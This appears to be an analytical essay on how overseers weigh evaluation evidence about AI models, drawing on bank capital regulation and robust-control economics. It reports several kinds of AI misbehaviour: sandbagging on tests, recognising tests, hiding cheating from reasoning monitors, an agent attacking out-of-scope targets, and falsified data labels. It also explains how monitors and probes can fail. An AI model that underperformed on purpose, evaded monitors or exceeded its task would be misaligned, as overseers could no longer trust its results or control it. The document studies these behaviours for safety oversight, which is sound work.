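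If the strong model is more biased, the overseer wants to cap it at 0.6 and the weak model at 0.8. The strong model then fails the test on purpose and gets the 0.8 cap. An overseer that believes the score does worse than one that never ran the test. The overseer does best by ignoring the score and setting a single cap of about 0.71.

Bergemann and colleagues prove both results for a continuous range of abilities. If bias falls with ability, caps that depend on test scores do as well as full knowledge would. If bias rises with ability, they do no better than a single cap. When bias rises and then falls, the overseer gives the same cap to models across a middle range of scores and a looser one to models whose scores prove they are very able. To find these caps, the overseer replaces the squared bias at each level of ability with the closest curve, by least squares, that never rises, subject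 to what each model can do. It then sets each cap at 1 minus the square root of that curve.

Failing a test doesn't show that a model lacks an ability. Passing shows that the model has it, but only if the test measures that ability, since a model that had seen the answers in training could pass without it.

Developers' policies often exempt a model from the stricter conditions for release if it scores below a danger threshold on capability tests. This can make sense if the main worry is misuse by people, because more capable models can do more harm and the model itself may have no reason to hide what it can do. But if the worry is that more capable models have worse aims, the policy gives those models a reason to fail the tests deliberately.

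The result also requires the overseer to know whether bias rises or falls with ability, which a test of ability can't show. An overseer that got the direction wrong would use test scores when it should ignore them.

### Finding models that hold back

In practice, whether a failure is informative depends on whether an overseer can detect sandbagging or stop it. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), led by the UK AI Security Institute, tested this by having a red team prepare five language models for a blue team to examine. Two sandbagged, doing worse on some tests than they could, and three were honest but had odd habits that might make them look suspicious. To establish each sandbagging model's true ability, the red team gave it a password that restored its full performance.

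The blue team first had 160 person-hours to study the five models without training them. It classified one correctly, missing one of the two sandbagging models and flagging all three honest ones as sandbagging. Calling every model honest would have produced three correct answers.

The blue team then got another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models on a few correct answers to the test questions. It found the sandbagging model it had missed but still classified only two of the five models correctly. In an earlier practice game with five simpler models, methods based only on the models' answers had mostly worked, although one sandbagging model went undetected.

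Taylor and colleagues say that ten models and a single blue team are too few to estimate detection rates from these counts. The red team had also trained the models directly to underperform, which might make them harder to catch than models that reason in writing about whether to underperform.

Getting the models to stop sandbagging was much easier than detecting which ones were doing it. Training on a single correct answer to a test question restored the full performance of every sandbagging model. It also improved some of the honest models, so improvement was a poor sign of sandbagging. But an overseer that wants to know what a model can do doesn't need to know whether it was sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers train models on the same kind of task as the test before measuring their ability.

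If this worked reliably, the overseer in the example could bring out the strong model's full ability even when that model is more biased. It could then give each model its best cap and reduce its average loss from 0.0468 to 0.0423.

The method worked only with examples of the task under test, and training on other tasks did not remove the sandbagging. An overseer that wanted to measure a dangerous ability would therefore need correct examples of the dangerous task. In the game, a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.1, supplied the answers, but the developer of the most capable model has no stronger model to supply them. Models with passwords may also be easier to bring back to full performance than models that hold back for their own reasons. Bergemann and colleagues cite work from 2026 in which models resisted training meant to draw out an ability.

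### Models that recognise tests

A model that can tell tests from real use can hold back in tests alone. Bergemann and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Needham and colleagues, in which leading models distinguished records of tests from records of real use much better than chance. They also cite system cards, the reports developers publish with new models. OpenAI's card for GPT-5 describes the model often reasoning in writing about the purpose of a test. According to Anthropic, a version of a model related to Mythos 5 became more aware of its grader during training. Opus 5 can tell tests from deployment when asked, though it rarely mentions this in more realistic tests. An overseer that counted only what Opus 5 wrote unprompted would therefore underestimate how often it could recognise a test.

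A model might notice that a scenario is artificial and still behave as it otherwise would. But Bergemann and colleagues also cite experiments from 2024 in which models deliberately did worse after being told that a high score would lead to restrictions or to training that removed their knowledge. These results show that models could respond to such an incentive. They don't show how often current models do, because the models tested are now old and the researchers had stated the incentive outright.

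A clean record is weaker evidence when the model often recognises tests. Suppose the overseer thinks the bias is equally likely to be 0 or 1/2, and that a biased model's bias appears in every test except those it recognises. If the model recognises each test independently with probability 90%, the overseer needs seven clean results to bring the chance of bias below 1/3, the point where a cap of 1 becomes better than a cap of 1/2. If the probability is 99%, the overseer needs 69. After 20 clean results, the chance of bias is still 45% at the 99% recognition rate, compared with 11% at the 90% rate.

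The calculation favours the overseer by assuming that a model recognises each test independently of the others. If all the tests share a feature that shows they are tests, a model that recognises one will probably recognise the rest, and further clean results add almost no evidence. Making the tests more varied and realistic would then help more than adding similar ones.

A model's uncertainty about whether it is being tested can help the overseer, though. A model that behaves well whenever it suspects a test, and often mistakes real use for one, will also behave well in much of its real work. A model can hide its bias in tests and act on it freely in deployment only if it can tell the two apart.

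### Banks that measured their own risk

Bank regulation provides better data on what happens when the overseen party's own evidence determines its restrictions. Regulators require banks to fund part of their lending with shareholders' money, known as capital, which absorbs losses before depositors or taxpayers do. Older rules sorted loans into a few broad categories, each with a fixed capital requirement. This encouraged banks to choose the riskiest loans in each category, because those paid more interest and needed no more capital.

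In 2007, an international agreement known as Basel II allowed banks to use their own risk models to set their capital requirements. A bank estimates the chance that each borrower will default within a year, and a higher estimate means a higher capital requirement. German supervisors approved a model only after the bank had used it internally for at least three years, and they required the bank to validate it every year afterwards.

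Behn, Haselmann and Vig tested the estimates in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (2021), using loan records from Germany's central bank. Of 1,603 banks, 45 adopted the new approach, and those 45 made about half the loans. Supervisors approved their models one loan portfolio at a time, so during the transition a bank reported default estimates for all its business loans, but only some of those estimates affected its capital requirement.

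This made it possible to compare banks that lent to the same firm in the same year, when one bank's estimate of the firm's chance of default counted towards its capital requirement and the other's did not yet count. Estimates that counted were 22% to 29% lower. For a typical loan, a gap of that size reduces the required capital by roughly an eighth.

The estimates were also lower than the actual default rates. Loans under the new approach had an average estimated default rate of 1.8%, but between 2.1% and 3.0% of them defaulted in each year from 2008 to 2012. For the other loans, banks' estimates were close to the actual rate or slightly too high.

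Under the rules, a small reduction in estimated risk saved the most capital at the low end of the scale, where the errors were also largest. The table divides the loans under the new approach into four equal groups.

| Estimated chance of default | Actual defaults as a multiple of the estimate | Capital required per €100 lent | Capital required using actual defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | about 9 | €1.90 | €6.10 |
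| 0.1% to 0.4% | 4.5 | €3.90 | €7.80 |
| 0.4% to 1.1% | 2.7 | €6.70 | €9.40 |
| Above 1.1% | 1.2 | €13.50 | €14.30 |

The capital figures are for loans without collateral. By a rough calculation, the banks would have had to hold another €34.7 billion, or 76% more, if they had used actual default rates. Banks with less capital to spare also gave lower estimates of default risk for the same firm, which is consistent with banks giving low estimates partly to save capital.

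The interest rates the banks charged suggest that they knew about the risk. On average, they charged 8.8% on loans whose estimates counted and 7.9% on the others, and they charged more on the first group even among loans to the same firm. An overseer might look for similar evidence that was produced for some purpose other than oversight. If a model does badly on a programming test but solves harder problems for customers every day, the overseer has reason to doubt the test. This won't work for abilities that the model has no reason to use in its ordinary work.

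Behn and colleagues found that banks barely changed their estimates for existing loans when those loans moved to the new approach and the estimates began to count. But estimates for loans made after the reform fell further below actual default rates than those for loans made in the year before it. One possible reason is that loan officers stopped recording unfavourable impressions of borrowers, which the models would otherwise have taken into account. The models approved for the new approach were, if anything, slightly better than the others at ranking borrowers by risk. Supervisors had approved them on a record from before the estimates counted, which did not show how banks would use the models afterwards.

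AI developers could run into the same problem when a test they have used for research becomes a condition of release. The developer then resembles the bank more than the model does, since the developer chooses the tests, runs them and gains from a reassuring result. Its staff would not have to falsify anything for the results to drift, just as the banks' staff did not have to.

The banks' models still contained useful information. Bruno, Marino and Nocera found that analysts forecast earnings more accurately, and disagreed less, for banks that relied more on such models. Banning the models might therefore leave outsiders knowing less about the banks.

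### Limiting what self-reported evidence can change

Regulators kept the models but limited how far they could lower a bank's capital requirement. A bank's capital has to be at least 8% of its risk-weighted assets, a total in which riskier loans count for more. Under the Basel Committee's *Risk-based capital requirements*, a bank calculates this total twice, once with its own models and once with standard formulas that apply to every bank. It then has to use the figure from its own models or 72.5% of the standard figure, whichever is higher. The 72.5% minimum is called the output floor.

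In the committee's example, a bank's own models give a total of 76 and the standard formulas give 140. The bank has to use at least 72.5% of the standard total, which is 101.5. Its minimum capital is then 8.1, compared with 6.1 under its own models and 11.2 under the standard formulas. A bank's own models can therefore reduce its requirement by at most 27.5% from the standard level.

The floor limits the damage from bad estimates but doesn't correct them. If a bank's true figure were 120 in this example, it could still report 101.5. A bank whose loans are safe enough to justify 76 has to hold more capital than it needs, and it no longer saves anything by making its loans safer. The floor is also only as accurate as the standard formulas, which ignore much of the difference in risk between one business loan and another.

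The Basel Committee's *Transitional arrangements* set the floor at 50% from 2023, rising to 72.5% in 2028. But the committee can't impose the floor, and the *Basel III Capital Floor Technical Note* from OSFI, Canada's bank regulator, describes adoption of the wider reforms as uneven. Canada has had the floor since 2023. *Basel III*, a summary from the financial trade body ISLA, lists a 72.5% floor among the changes in EU law published in 2024. US regulators withdrew their 2023 proposal and issued new ones in March 2026, according to the R Street Institute's *Basel Capital Proposals Are Getting a Much-Needed Update* (2026).

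After the trial in the worked example, an overseer could use a similar limit, letting good behaviour loosen the cap from 1/2 to 3/4 but no further. A more biased model would then gain nothing by appearing less biased than 1/4, although it would still have a reason to pretend its bias was 1/4.

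## How long knowledge of a model stays true

Limiting how far a trial can loosen the cap protects an overseer from a model that was pretending. The limit also helps when the model behaved honestly in the trial but has changed since. The developer may have retrained or replaced it. Its surroundings may have changed, for example if it now has new tools, longer tasks or other agents to work with. Or the oversight itself may have put pressure on the property it relies on.

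Economists dealt with a similar problem in the 1970s. Unemployment had tended to be low when inflation was high, so some governments hoped to lower unemployment by accepting higher inflation. Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that such regularities reflect how people behave under existing policy, so they may vanish when the policy changes. Once workers and firms expect higher inflation, they build it into wages and prices, and unemployment goes back up. Charles Goodhart, then at the Bank of England, had made a similar point about the money supply in 1975. Goodhart's law holds that a statistical regularity tends to break down once policymakers use it for control. Lucas wanted economists to rely instead on things that policy doesn't change, such as people's tastes and the available technology. Likewise, an overseer would want to rely on properties of a model that can't be lost just because someone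 relies on them.

### Why models reason in writing

A model's written reasoning is the best-studied case, because a monitor that reads it can catch much that actions alone don't show. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) calls this a "new and fragile opportunity". It says the reasoning may be informative either because the model needs to write out its reasoning or because it merely tends to.

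Models need to write out their reasoning on hard tasks because of the transformer, the design behind nearly all leading language models. A transformer processes text through a fixed stack of layers, and information can get from a late layer back to an early one only if the model writes it down and reads it again. Any long enough chain of steps therefore has to pass through the written text. On easier tasks, a model may not need to write out its reasoning but may still tend to do so.

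A model's need to write out its reasoning is closer to what Lucas was looking for than its habit of doing so. Training can remove the habit without making the model more capable, but the model loses the need only when it can do the task without writing. Even while the need lasts, it guarantees only that some of the reasoning appears in the text. The model could write it in a form nobody understands, or leave out the part that matters.

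Korbak and colleagues list several ways developers could lose readable reasoning, some of which are ordinary changes to the model. In reinforcement learning, where a model learns from rewards, developers often reward only the final answer, so more of this training might let the reasoning drift from normal language. New designs might also let models reason at length without producing text.

Oversight can also make knowledge of a model outdated. Researchers at OpenAI found in 2025 that when a monitor's verdict on a model's reasoning became part of the training reward, models could learn to keep cheating without revealing it in their reasoning. Unlike Lucas's workers, who had to anticipate a policy to defeat it, a model needs no foresight, because training reinforces whatever earns the reward, including cheating that the monitor misses.

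Keeping a monitor's verdict out of the reward may not be enough to keep training from affecting the model's reasoning. If a developer trains final answers to look good, the reasoning may change too, because the same parts of the model produce both. A developer might also use a monitor to find training tasks that reward cheating, and then fix them. Korbak and colleagues point out that this could still put pressure on the reasoning over many training runs, because the cheating that survives would be the kind the monitor didn't detect.

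Developers can also apply pressure by accident. OpenAI has a policy against directly grading reasoning, but discovered in 2026 that it had done so in some training runs for GPT-5.4 Thinking and several other released models. It found no clear evidence that this had made the models harder to monitor. At Anthropic, a similar error exposed the reasoning to graders in 8% of reinforcement learning episodes for Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* notes that Anthropic relied little on readable reasoning in its case that its models were safe, so preserving it was not a top priority. An overseer that does rely on readable reasoning needs evidence of what training rewarded, as well as a policy on what it should reward.

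### How readable reasoning fared in 2026

Developers have to keep measuring a model's reasoning to know whether it is still readable. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes having a language model rate whether a person could follow the reasoning and whether it contains the steps needed to reach the answer. OpenAI also measures how well a model can control its reasoning on request. A model that can't do this is less likely to be able to disguise its reasoning from a monitor.

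In March 2026, OpenAI reported that models' reasoning was generally easy to monitor and that models struggled to control it. Six months later, it reported that GPT-6 Astra could control its reasoning far more often than earlier models. The test pairs exam questions with instructions about how to write the reasoning, such as avoiding certain words or alternating capital and small letters. Longer reasoning is harder to control, so OpenAI compared passages of similar length (750 to 1,250 tokens). GPT-5.5 followed the instruction in 1.7% of them, GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1% and Astra in 60.9%.

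Control is an ability that a model may never use to mislead anyone. But Astra's reasoning also gave monitors less evidence than Sol's when nobody asked Astra to hide anything, largely because its reasoning was shorter and more often empty or nearly empty. In several tests, the gap largely closed when OpenAI compared longer passages of equal length.

It did not close in two tests. One test used health questions where the patient's opinion could influence the answer. Astra's answers shifted, but its reasoning gave a justification that looked independent of the opinion. Its final answers acknowledged such influences more often than Sol's did, so an overseer that read only the reasoning would have missed this improvement.

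OpenAI is fairly confident that it applied no significant direct pressure to Astra's reasoning, and quite confident that changes to the model's design don't explain the greater control. Control rose during reinforcement learning, along with the ability to do tasks without written reasoning. Tests by the UK AI Security Institute suggest that Astra may now manage tasks about ten times longer without written reasoning than it could before. If so, avoiding Goodhart's problem was not enough to preserve the property, because ordinary progress reduced Astra's need to write out its reasoning.

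OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide the reasoning a task requires inside unrelated text. A monitor can therefore still read Astra's reasoning on tasks hard enough to require writing it out, but there are fewer such tasks than before.

OpenAI expects chain-of-thought monitorability to keep declining. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (OpenAI, 2026) traces the decline to several stages of development. Base models that predict text better can do more without written reasoning, and so can models with certain design changes. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase a model's control over its written reasoning. These two abilities are imperfect proxies for how well a monitor would do, but together they indicate that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor by reading their reasoning.

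### The same model in new surroundings

A model's behaviour can change a great deal without any retraining. The UK AI Security Institute gave Astra simulated cybersecurity tasks in which internet access seemed to be on by accident. Astra attacked targets outside the task in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 (0.4%) when they more explicitly ruled it out. An overseer that had measured only the second version would have underestimated the rate of violations under the first by a factor of 30. Astra often considered that the setting might be simulated, so neither rate is a reliable estimate for real use.

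Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found a similar effect in a simulated research task. Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, but in none of 20,000 runs where the prompt explained the harm that inaccurate data would cause.

Knowledge of a model may also fail to hold when its settings change. Users can choose how much effort a model puts into reasoning, and at medium effort Astra wrote much less than Sol and scored lower on almost every test of whether a monitor could read its reasoning. A monitor checked only at high effort might do much worse at medium. Working with other agents also puts a model in situations that never arise when it works alone. For example, OpenAI now tests whether Astra follows unauthorized instructions it finds on a message board.

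Some changes in how a model is run hardly matter. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) examined whether activation probes give the same verdicts when a developer changes a model's numerical precision or the number of requests it processes together. When the probe read the user's prompt, fewer than one verdict in a thousand changed. When it read the model's answer as the model wrote it, verdicts changed more often, but almost only where small numerical differences had led the model to choose different words. Overall accuracy did not reflect many of these changes, because new errors offset corrected ones.

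### Detectors on successor models

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes as the first layer of the company's internal monitoring. A developer that uses probes this way needs to know whether they still work after each update to the model.

In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes to detect harmful requests on four base models, which had learned only to predict text. Tsatsos then applied each probe unchanged to two successors of its base model: the developer's own chat model and a reasoning model that DeepSeek had made by training the base model on output from R1.

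The direction that separates safe from harmful requests in the activations had turned by 17 to 35 degrees, but the score for ranking harmful against safe requests changed by only −0.011 to +0.027 on the main test set and −0.015 to +0.053 on an independent set. A fixed boundary can still separate two groups after the direction between them has turned somewhat. In the reasoning models, the turn alone would have left 82% to 86% of the separation between the groups, and the probes actually kept 88% to 98%.

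The probes' faults carried over too. On the independent set, they flagged 29% to 42% of harmless requests that sounded harmful. They were partly detecting alarming language, which a successor is likely to represent similarly. The study also leaves out successors made by reinforcement learning alone, because the available ones barely differed from their base models. Astra's control over its reasoning rose during reinforcement learning, so results for lightly trained models may not apply to it.

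Probes can sometimes transfer between models of very different sizes. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) reports that a probe developed on a 1-billion-parameter Llama model had a ranking score of 0.948 on a 70-billion-parameter one, compared with 0.960 for a probe trained on the larger model. A probe transferred from the larger model to the smaller one scored near chance, but even a probe trained on the smaller model reached only 0.682 on it, so that model may have had little for any probe to detect.

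Fine-tuning a model can also shift a probe's scores while largely preserving its direction. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) tests a probe that measures whether a model treats statements as true, using versions of a model fine-tuned to play 30 characters. The researchers scored the original and fine-tuned models with both the original probe and one retrained for each character. On average, fine-tuning the model moved the scores by 0.32 and retraining the probe moved them by 0.40. The two effects were nearly independent, which suggests that fine-tuning largely preserved the direction. Because retraining shifts the scores, a developer that retrains a probe should also reset its alarm threshold.

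These results are much better than those for lie detectors, which did badly on models trained to conceal something. Developers had not trained any of the successors above to hide what the probes were meant to detect. If training did reward a model for evading a probe, good transfer to an ordinary chat model would be little evidence that the probe still worked.

### What it costs to check again

In the worked example, suppose the model is unbiased today and each new version has a 10% chance of introducing a lasting bias of 1/2. If the overseer never retests, a cap of 1 does better than a cap of 1/2 through the third new version. By the fourth, the chance of bias is 34%, and the cap of 1/2 does better. A cap of 3/4 beats both from the first new version to the eighth, so relying partly on old knowledge works for longer than relying on it fully.

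A retest that revealed the bias would lower the loss by 0.006 per action after one new version and by 0.012 after four, even if the overseer would have used the best cap for its beliefs without the retest. The total benefit also depends on how many actions the model takes before the next release, so if a developer releases versions twice as often, each retest helps with half as many actions.

OpenAI's releases in 2026 left little time for testing. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) appeared on 5 March and Astra's card on 3 September. Several more followed within 75 days:

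- On 7 October, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) covered an update to two other models in the GPT-6 series.
- On 26 October, OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) introduced GPT-6.1 Terra.
- On 30 October, OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) covered a model for the life sciences.
- On 17 November, OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) introduced new versions of Astra and Sol.

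The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, as reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, lists at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations of serious risks. That is four weeks, which is more than a third of the time between Astra and GPT-6.2 and longer than the 22 days between Terra and GPT-6.2. Teams can run evaluations in parallel and start before a release, but they can't fully test a version the developer is still changing.

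Outside testers may get far less time. Apollo had three days with Astra and could see its reasoning for two of them. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it found were not substantial evidence either way, because the time was short and Astra's reasoning often showed that it suspected a test.

Retraining a probe takes comparatively little work. It requires a few hundred labelled examples, a run of the new model on each and a simple calculation. A developer can reuse the examples for a probe that detects harmful requests, because a request is harmful whichever model receives it. A probe that detects lies takes more work, because the developer has to establish what the new model believes.

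Relying on old results can also make oversight too strict. OpenAI replayed 54,218 of its employees' coding tasks with both Astra and Sol. Its monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol, but flagged searches for passwords and other credentials more often for Astra. Rules fitted to Sol would therefore have been stricter than necessary for Astra in most respects, but too loose on credential searches.

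### When an earlier model's results may stand

Regulators have to decide when a developer may reuse what it learned about an earlier model. The EU Code is a voluntary way to comply with the EU's AI Act. The European Commission says the Code's safety chapter concerns only the few companies that provide the most advanced models. The Code lets a provider skip some checks if a model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The provider must show this separately for each major risk, such as cyberattacks or loss of control.

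The provider first needs a safe reference model. This can be a model that has been through the full risk assessment, with acceptable results and a report to the EU's AI Office. It can also be a model that was on the market before the Code's safety chapter came out, even without that assessment. In either case, the provider must know enough about how the model works and have no other reason to think its risks are unacceptable.

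The provider then has to meet three conditions for the new model:

- It foresees no materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm.
- The new model scores no higher than the reference model on short tests of general ability and of abilities relevant to the risk. The provider may disregard minor increases that don't materially raise the risk.
- It knows of no difference in abilities, tendencies or safeguards that it could reasonably expect to raise the risk materially, and has no other grounds to think the risk is higher.

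It must also leave a safety margin for measurement error and gaps in its knowledge.

A provider that meets these conditions doesn't have to bring in independent evaluators for that risk or give outside researchers free access to study it after release. If the model qualifies for every risk, the provider can also skip the six-monthly updates to its report.

Most flagship models will fail the test of ability, because developers design them to be more capable than earlier models. The exemption is more useful for smaller or cheaper versions. But equal ability doesn't guarantee equally readable reasoning or similar aims. The third condition covers such differences only if the provider knows about them or has other grounds for concern, and a provider that never measures how readable the reasoning is may not notice a decline. Low scores may also come from sandbagging, so the Code requires providers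 to use methods that reduce this risk.

If the reference model loses its status, the provider has six months to find another or carry out the checks it skipped. OpenAI took the same time to go from GPT-5.4 Thinking to Astra. A provider could therefore rely on a comparison that is no longer valid for much of a model's commercial life.

Once a model is on sale, the provider must update its risk report when it has reason to think its case for the model's safety no longer holds, for example after further training, new tools, more computing power per answer or a serious incident. If the provider makes such a change deliberately, it must finish a full assessment before releasing the changed model, though it can reuse parts of earlier assessments that are still appropriate. The report must also state the conditions under which the safety case would fail. A provider that relies on readable reasoning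 could list a specific drop in a monitor's detection rate as one of them.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* sets out safeguards for each stage of a model's use: containment during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during internal use, and further protection after release. For Astra-based models, OpenAI introduced alignment tests that can block internal use, followed by a period of restricted access before staff can use the models widely as coding agents. It also monitors all of the models' tool use, which could reveal changes that pre-release tests missed.

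A retrained version of Astra with the same test scores as the original might qualify for the EU exemption and so avoid outside evaluation. Under OpenAI's procedure, it would still have to pass the alignment tests before wide internal use. But OpenAI would run those tests itself and control their schedule.

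## What evidence would justify relying on a model's properties

How sure an overseer needs to be about a model depends on what it gains if it is right and what it loses if it is wrong. Let p be the chance that the model lacks a property the overseer would like to rely on. Compared with a cautious rule that ignores the property, relying on it brings a gain g if the model has it and an added loss l if it doesn't. Relying on it is better on average when p·l is less than (1 − p)·g, or

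p < g/(g + l).

In the worked example, where the property is a bias of 0, g is 1/24 and l is 1/12, so the threshold is again 1/3.

The overseer can also apply the rule one step at a time. Raising the cap from 1/2 to 3/4 gains 7/192 or loses 5/192, while raising it from 3/4 to 1 gains 1/192 or loses 11/192, so a cap of 3/4 beats caps of 1/2 and 1 when p is between 1/12 and 7/12.

The threshold is much stricter when failures are expensive. Suppose a developer has people review every code change a model makes. Skipping a review saves $10, but letting through a harmful change that a reviewer would have stopped costs $100,000. Here l is 10,000 times g, so the developer should stop reviewing only if fewer than about 1 in 10,000 changes are harmful. The developer can estimate p by counting because it is a frequency in this case, whereas in the worked example it is a degree of belief about a single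 fact.

### What a clean record can show

If a share q of a model's changes is harmful, the chance of finding no harmful changes in n independent trials is (1 − q)ⁿ, or about e^(−qn). This falls to 5% when qn is about 3, so a tester who finds none in n trials can be 95% confident that q is below about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

The developer in the example would need about 30,000 harmless changes in a row. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives the exact figure as 29,956. Reviewing that many would cost $300,000, which the developer would recover only after accepting another 30,000 changes without review. If one of the reviewed changes were harmful, the developer would need to review about 47,000 in total to establish the same limit.

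95% confidence means that if the true rate were 1 in 10,000 or higher, a record this clean would occur at most one time in twenty. The chance that the rate is lower depends on what the developer believed before the trials. A developer that initially considered every rate between 0 and 1 equally likely would expect a rate of 1/(n + 2) after n clean trials, so about 10,000 clean trials would bring the expected rate down to 1 in 10,000.

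Most tests are much shorter. *ANI-Gamut* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that operate networks, plans for a few hundred runs per setting to show that agents cause damage less than 1% of the time. A perfect score on AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful prompts, puts an upper limit of 1 in 174 on the failure rate. The largest of the eight test sets that Kaur examined has 2,100 items, so a perfect score on it would lower that limit to 1 in 701. By the rule for relying on a property, a perfect AdvBench score would be enough only if the harm from a failure were no more than about 170 times the gain.

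Developers can run larger tests, but these may reveal misbehaviour. In OpenAI's replay of its employees' coding tasks, the monitor flagged serious misbehaviour by Astra about once in 1,600 tasks.

The number of trials can also make the evidence look stronger than it is. Test writers often produce many versions of the same prompt, and a model tends to respond to them similarly. If each prompt has 25 versions and results for the same prompt have a correlation of 0.1, then 30,000 trials provide only as much evidence as about 8,800 independent ones. If n independent trials show no failures, the 95% upper limit on the true failure rate is about 3/n, but a scorer that misses half the failures doubles that limit to 6/n.

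### What a clean record leaves open

The rule of three bounds the failure rate only under the conditions of the test. Suppose a certain kind of request makes up one in a million test cases but one in a hundred real ones, and the model always fails on it. A run of 30,000 tests then has a 97% chance of showing no failures, even though the model fails on 1% of real requests. More tests of the same kind would reveal this very slowly.

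To see how closely test prompts resemble real use, Kaur compared AdvBench and another set of harmful prompts with 9,089 queries from real users. The test prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as to the real queries. But the real queries came from ordinary use, so the comparison doesn't show how well the tests represent real attacks.

The developer that reviews code can avoid part of this problem by counting changes the model makes in its ordinary work. But the model might behave differently once people stop reviewing its changes.

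If a model could hide a property, trials can show only so much about it, no matter how many are run. For example, if there is a 1% chance that a model has a harmful aim, recognises every trial as a test and behaves well throughout, a clean record cannot bring the probability of a harmful aim below 1%. Relying on the model's aims would then be worthwhile only if the harm from being wrong were less than 99 times the benefit from being right.

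### Guarding against what the data could not rule out

An overseer therefore has to decide which possibilities to plan for after its tests find no problems. The economists Lars Hansen and Thomas Sargent developed a way to base this decision on the amount of data. *A Quartet of Semigroups for Model Specification, Robustness, Prices of Risk* (Anderson, Hansen and Sargent, 2003) considers a decision-maker who uses one model of the economy but regards it as an approximation. Because the decision-maker has limited data and cannot distinguish this model from many similar ones, they look for a rule that works well under all of them.

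The detection error probability measures how hard two models are to tell apart. Suppose each model is equally likely to have produced the data, and a statistician picks the one under which the data are more likely. The detection error probability is the chance that this pick is wrong. It is 1/2 if the models cannot be told apart from the data, and close to 0 if the difference is obvious. The decision-maker chooses a threshold and guards against every alternative whose detection error probability is at least that high. *Sovereign Default Risk and Uncertainty Premia* (2015), which applies the method to government debt, uses a threshold of 0.2.

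In the worked example, an overseer that believed the bias was 0 had to decide how far from 0 it might really be. Suppose it has watched 25 actions and estimated the right action each time, with a normally distributed error of standard deviation 0.3. A bias of 0.1 then has a detection error probability of 0.2. If the overseer uses 0.2 as its threshold, it guards against any bias up to 0.1 by setting the cap at 0.9. After 100 actions, with the same threshold, it only has to allow for biases up to 0.05 and can raise the cap to 0.95. With 25 actions and a stricter threshold of 0.05, it has to allow for biases up to 0.2 and lower the cap to 0.8.

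The rule of three is equivalent to a threshold of 0.025. If one model never fails and the other fails at a rate of 3/n, the statistician errs only when the second model is the true one but produces no failures. The probability of this is half of 5%. A threshold of 0.2 would be much more lenient, corresponding to a failure rate of about 0.9/n.

If a model hides its bias whenever someone checks, the overseer sees the same data it would see from an unbiased model. The detection error probability then stays at 1/2 however many actions the overseer watches, so the method requires the overseer to keep guarding against that bias. *Acknowledging Misspecification in Macroeconomic Theory* (Hansen and Sargent, 2001) describes an economy in which even unlimited data would not reveal to decision-makers that their model is mistaken.

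The method also depends on the model the decision-maker starts from. *Seventy Years of Identifying the Phillips Curve and the Policy Rule* (2026) objects that the method only gives a range around that model's answer. In studies of monetary policy, how economists expressed their doubt affected whether that doubt made the best policy more or less aggressive. An overseer could similarly get the wrong kind of protection if it allowed for a slightly larger bias but not for the possibility that the model it oversees behaves well only during checks.

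More data would narrow the range of possibilities, but at some point gathering it is no longer worthwhile. *Rational Misspecification* (Eilat and Eliaz, 2024) proposes that, for a decision-maker without a prior, a better model is worth no more than the maximum regret from keeping its present choice, given what it already knows. An overseer that knows only that the bias is at most 1/2, and sets the cap at 1/2, could regret up to 1/24 per action. If it rules out biases above 1/4 and raises the cap to 3/4, its maximum regret falls to 1/192, so the limit on what further study is worth falls to an eighth of its earlier value.

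### Comparing kinds of evidence

A test for a fixed fault in a model, such as a dangerous ability or aim, is useful to the extent that its result changes the odds that the model has the fault. An overseer can calculate the change by comparing how likely a reassuring result is from a model without the fault and from a model with it. If the result is nine times as likely from a model without the fault, it divides the odds that the model has the fault by nine.

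The table gives this factor for several kinds of result. The figures for prompts and expert attempts come from Kaur's illustrations of the method, so they don't describe particular tests.

| Reassuring result | Assumption | Odds of an unsafe model divided by |
|---|---|---|
| 520 prompts, no failures | Unsafe models fail 1 in 100 times, safe ones half as often | 14 |
| 520 prompts, no failures | Unsafe models fail 1 in 1,000 times, safe ones half as often | 1.3 |
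| Experts try to provoke harmful behaviour and fail | They would succeed with 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones | 9 |
| Experts try to provoke harmful behaviour and fail | They would succeed with 90% of unsafe models and 85% of safe ones | 1.5 |
| Detector finds nothing | It is right 85% of the time with either kind of model | 5.7 |
| Detector finds nothing | It is right 65% of the time with either kind of model | 1.9 |

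If the experts provoke harm from safe models almost as often as from unsafe ones, their failure to provoke it is weak evidence that a model is safe, even if they usually succeed with unsafe models. Each attempt counts as one observation, however many prompts it takes, because the experts choose each prompt based on the previous answer.

A model can hide an ability but can't fake one, so demonstrations justify relying on what a model can do, such as a monitor's ability to recognise a known attack, but not on what it seems unable to do.

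**Failed attempts to elicit an ability** can support a claim that a model lacks it, if the attempts would probably have succeeded with a model that had it. If each attempt would succeed 90% of the time with such a model and never with one that lacked the ability, each independent failure divides the odds that the model has the ability by ten. Starting from even odds, four such failures bring p down to 1 in 10,001, which just reaches the threshold when l is 10,000 times g.

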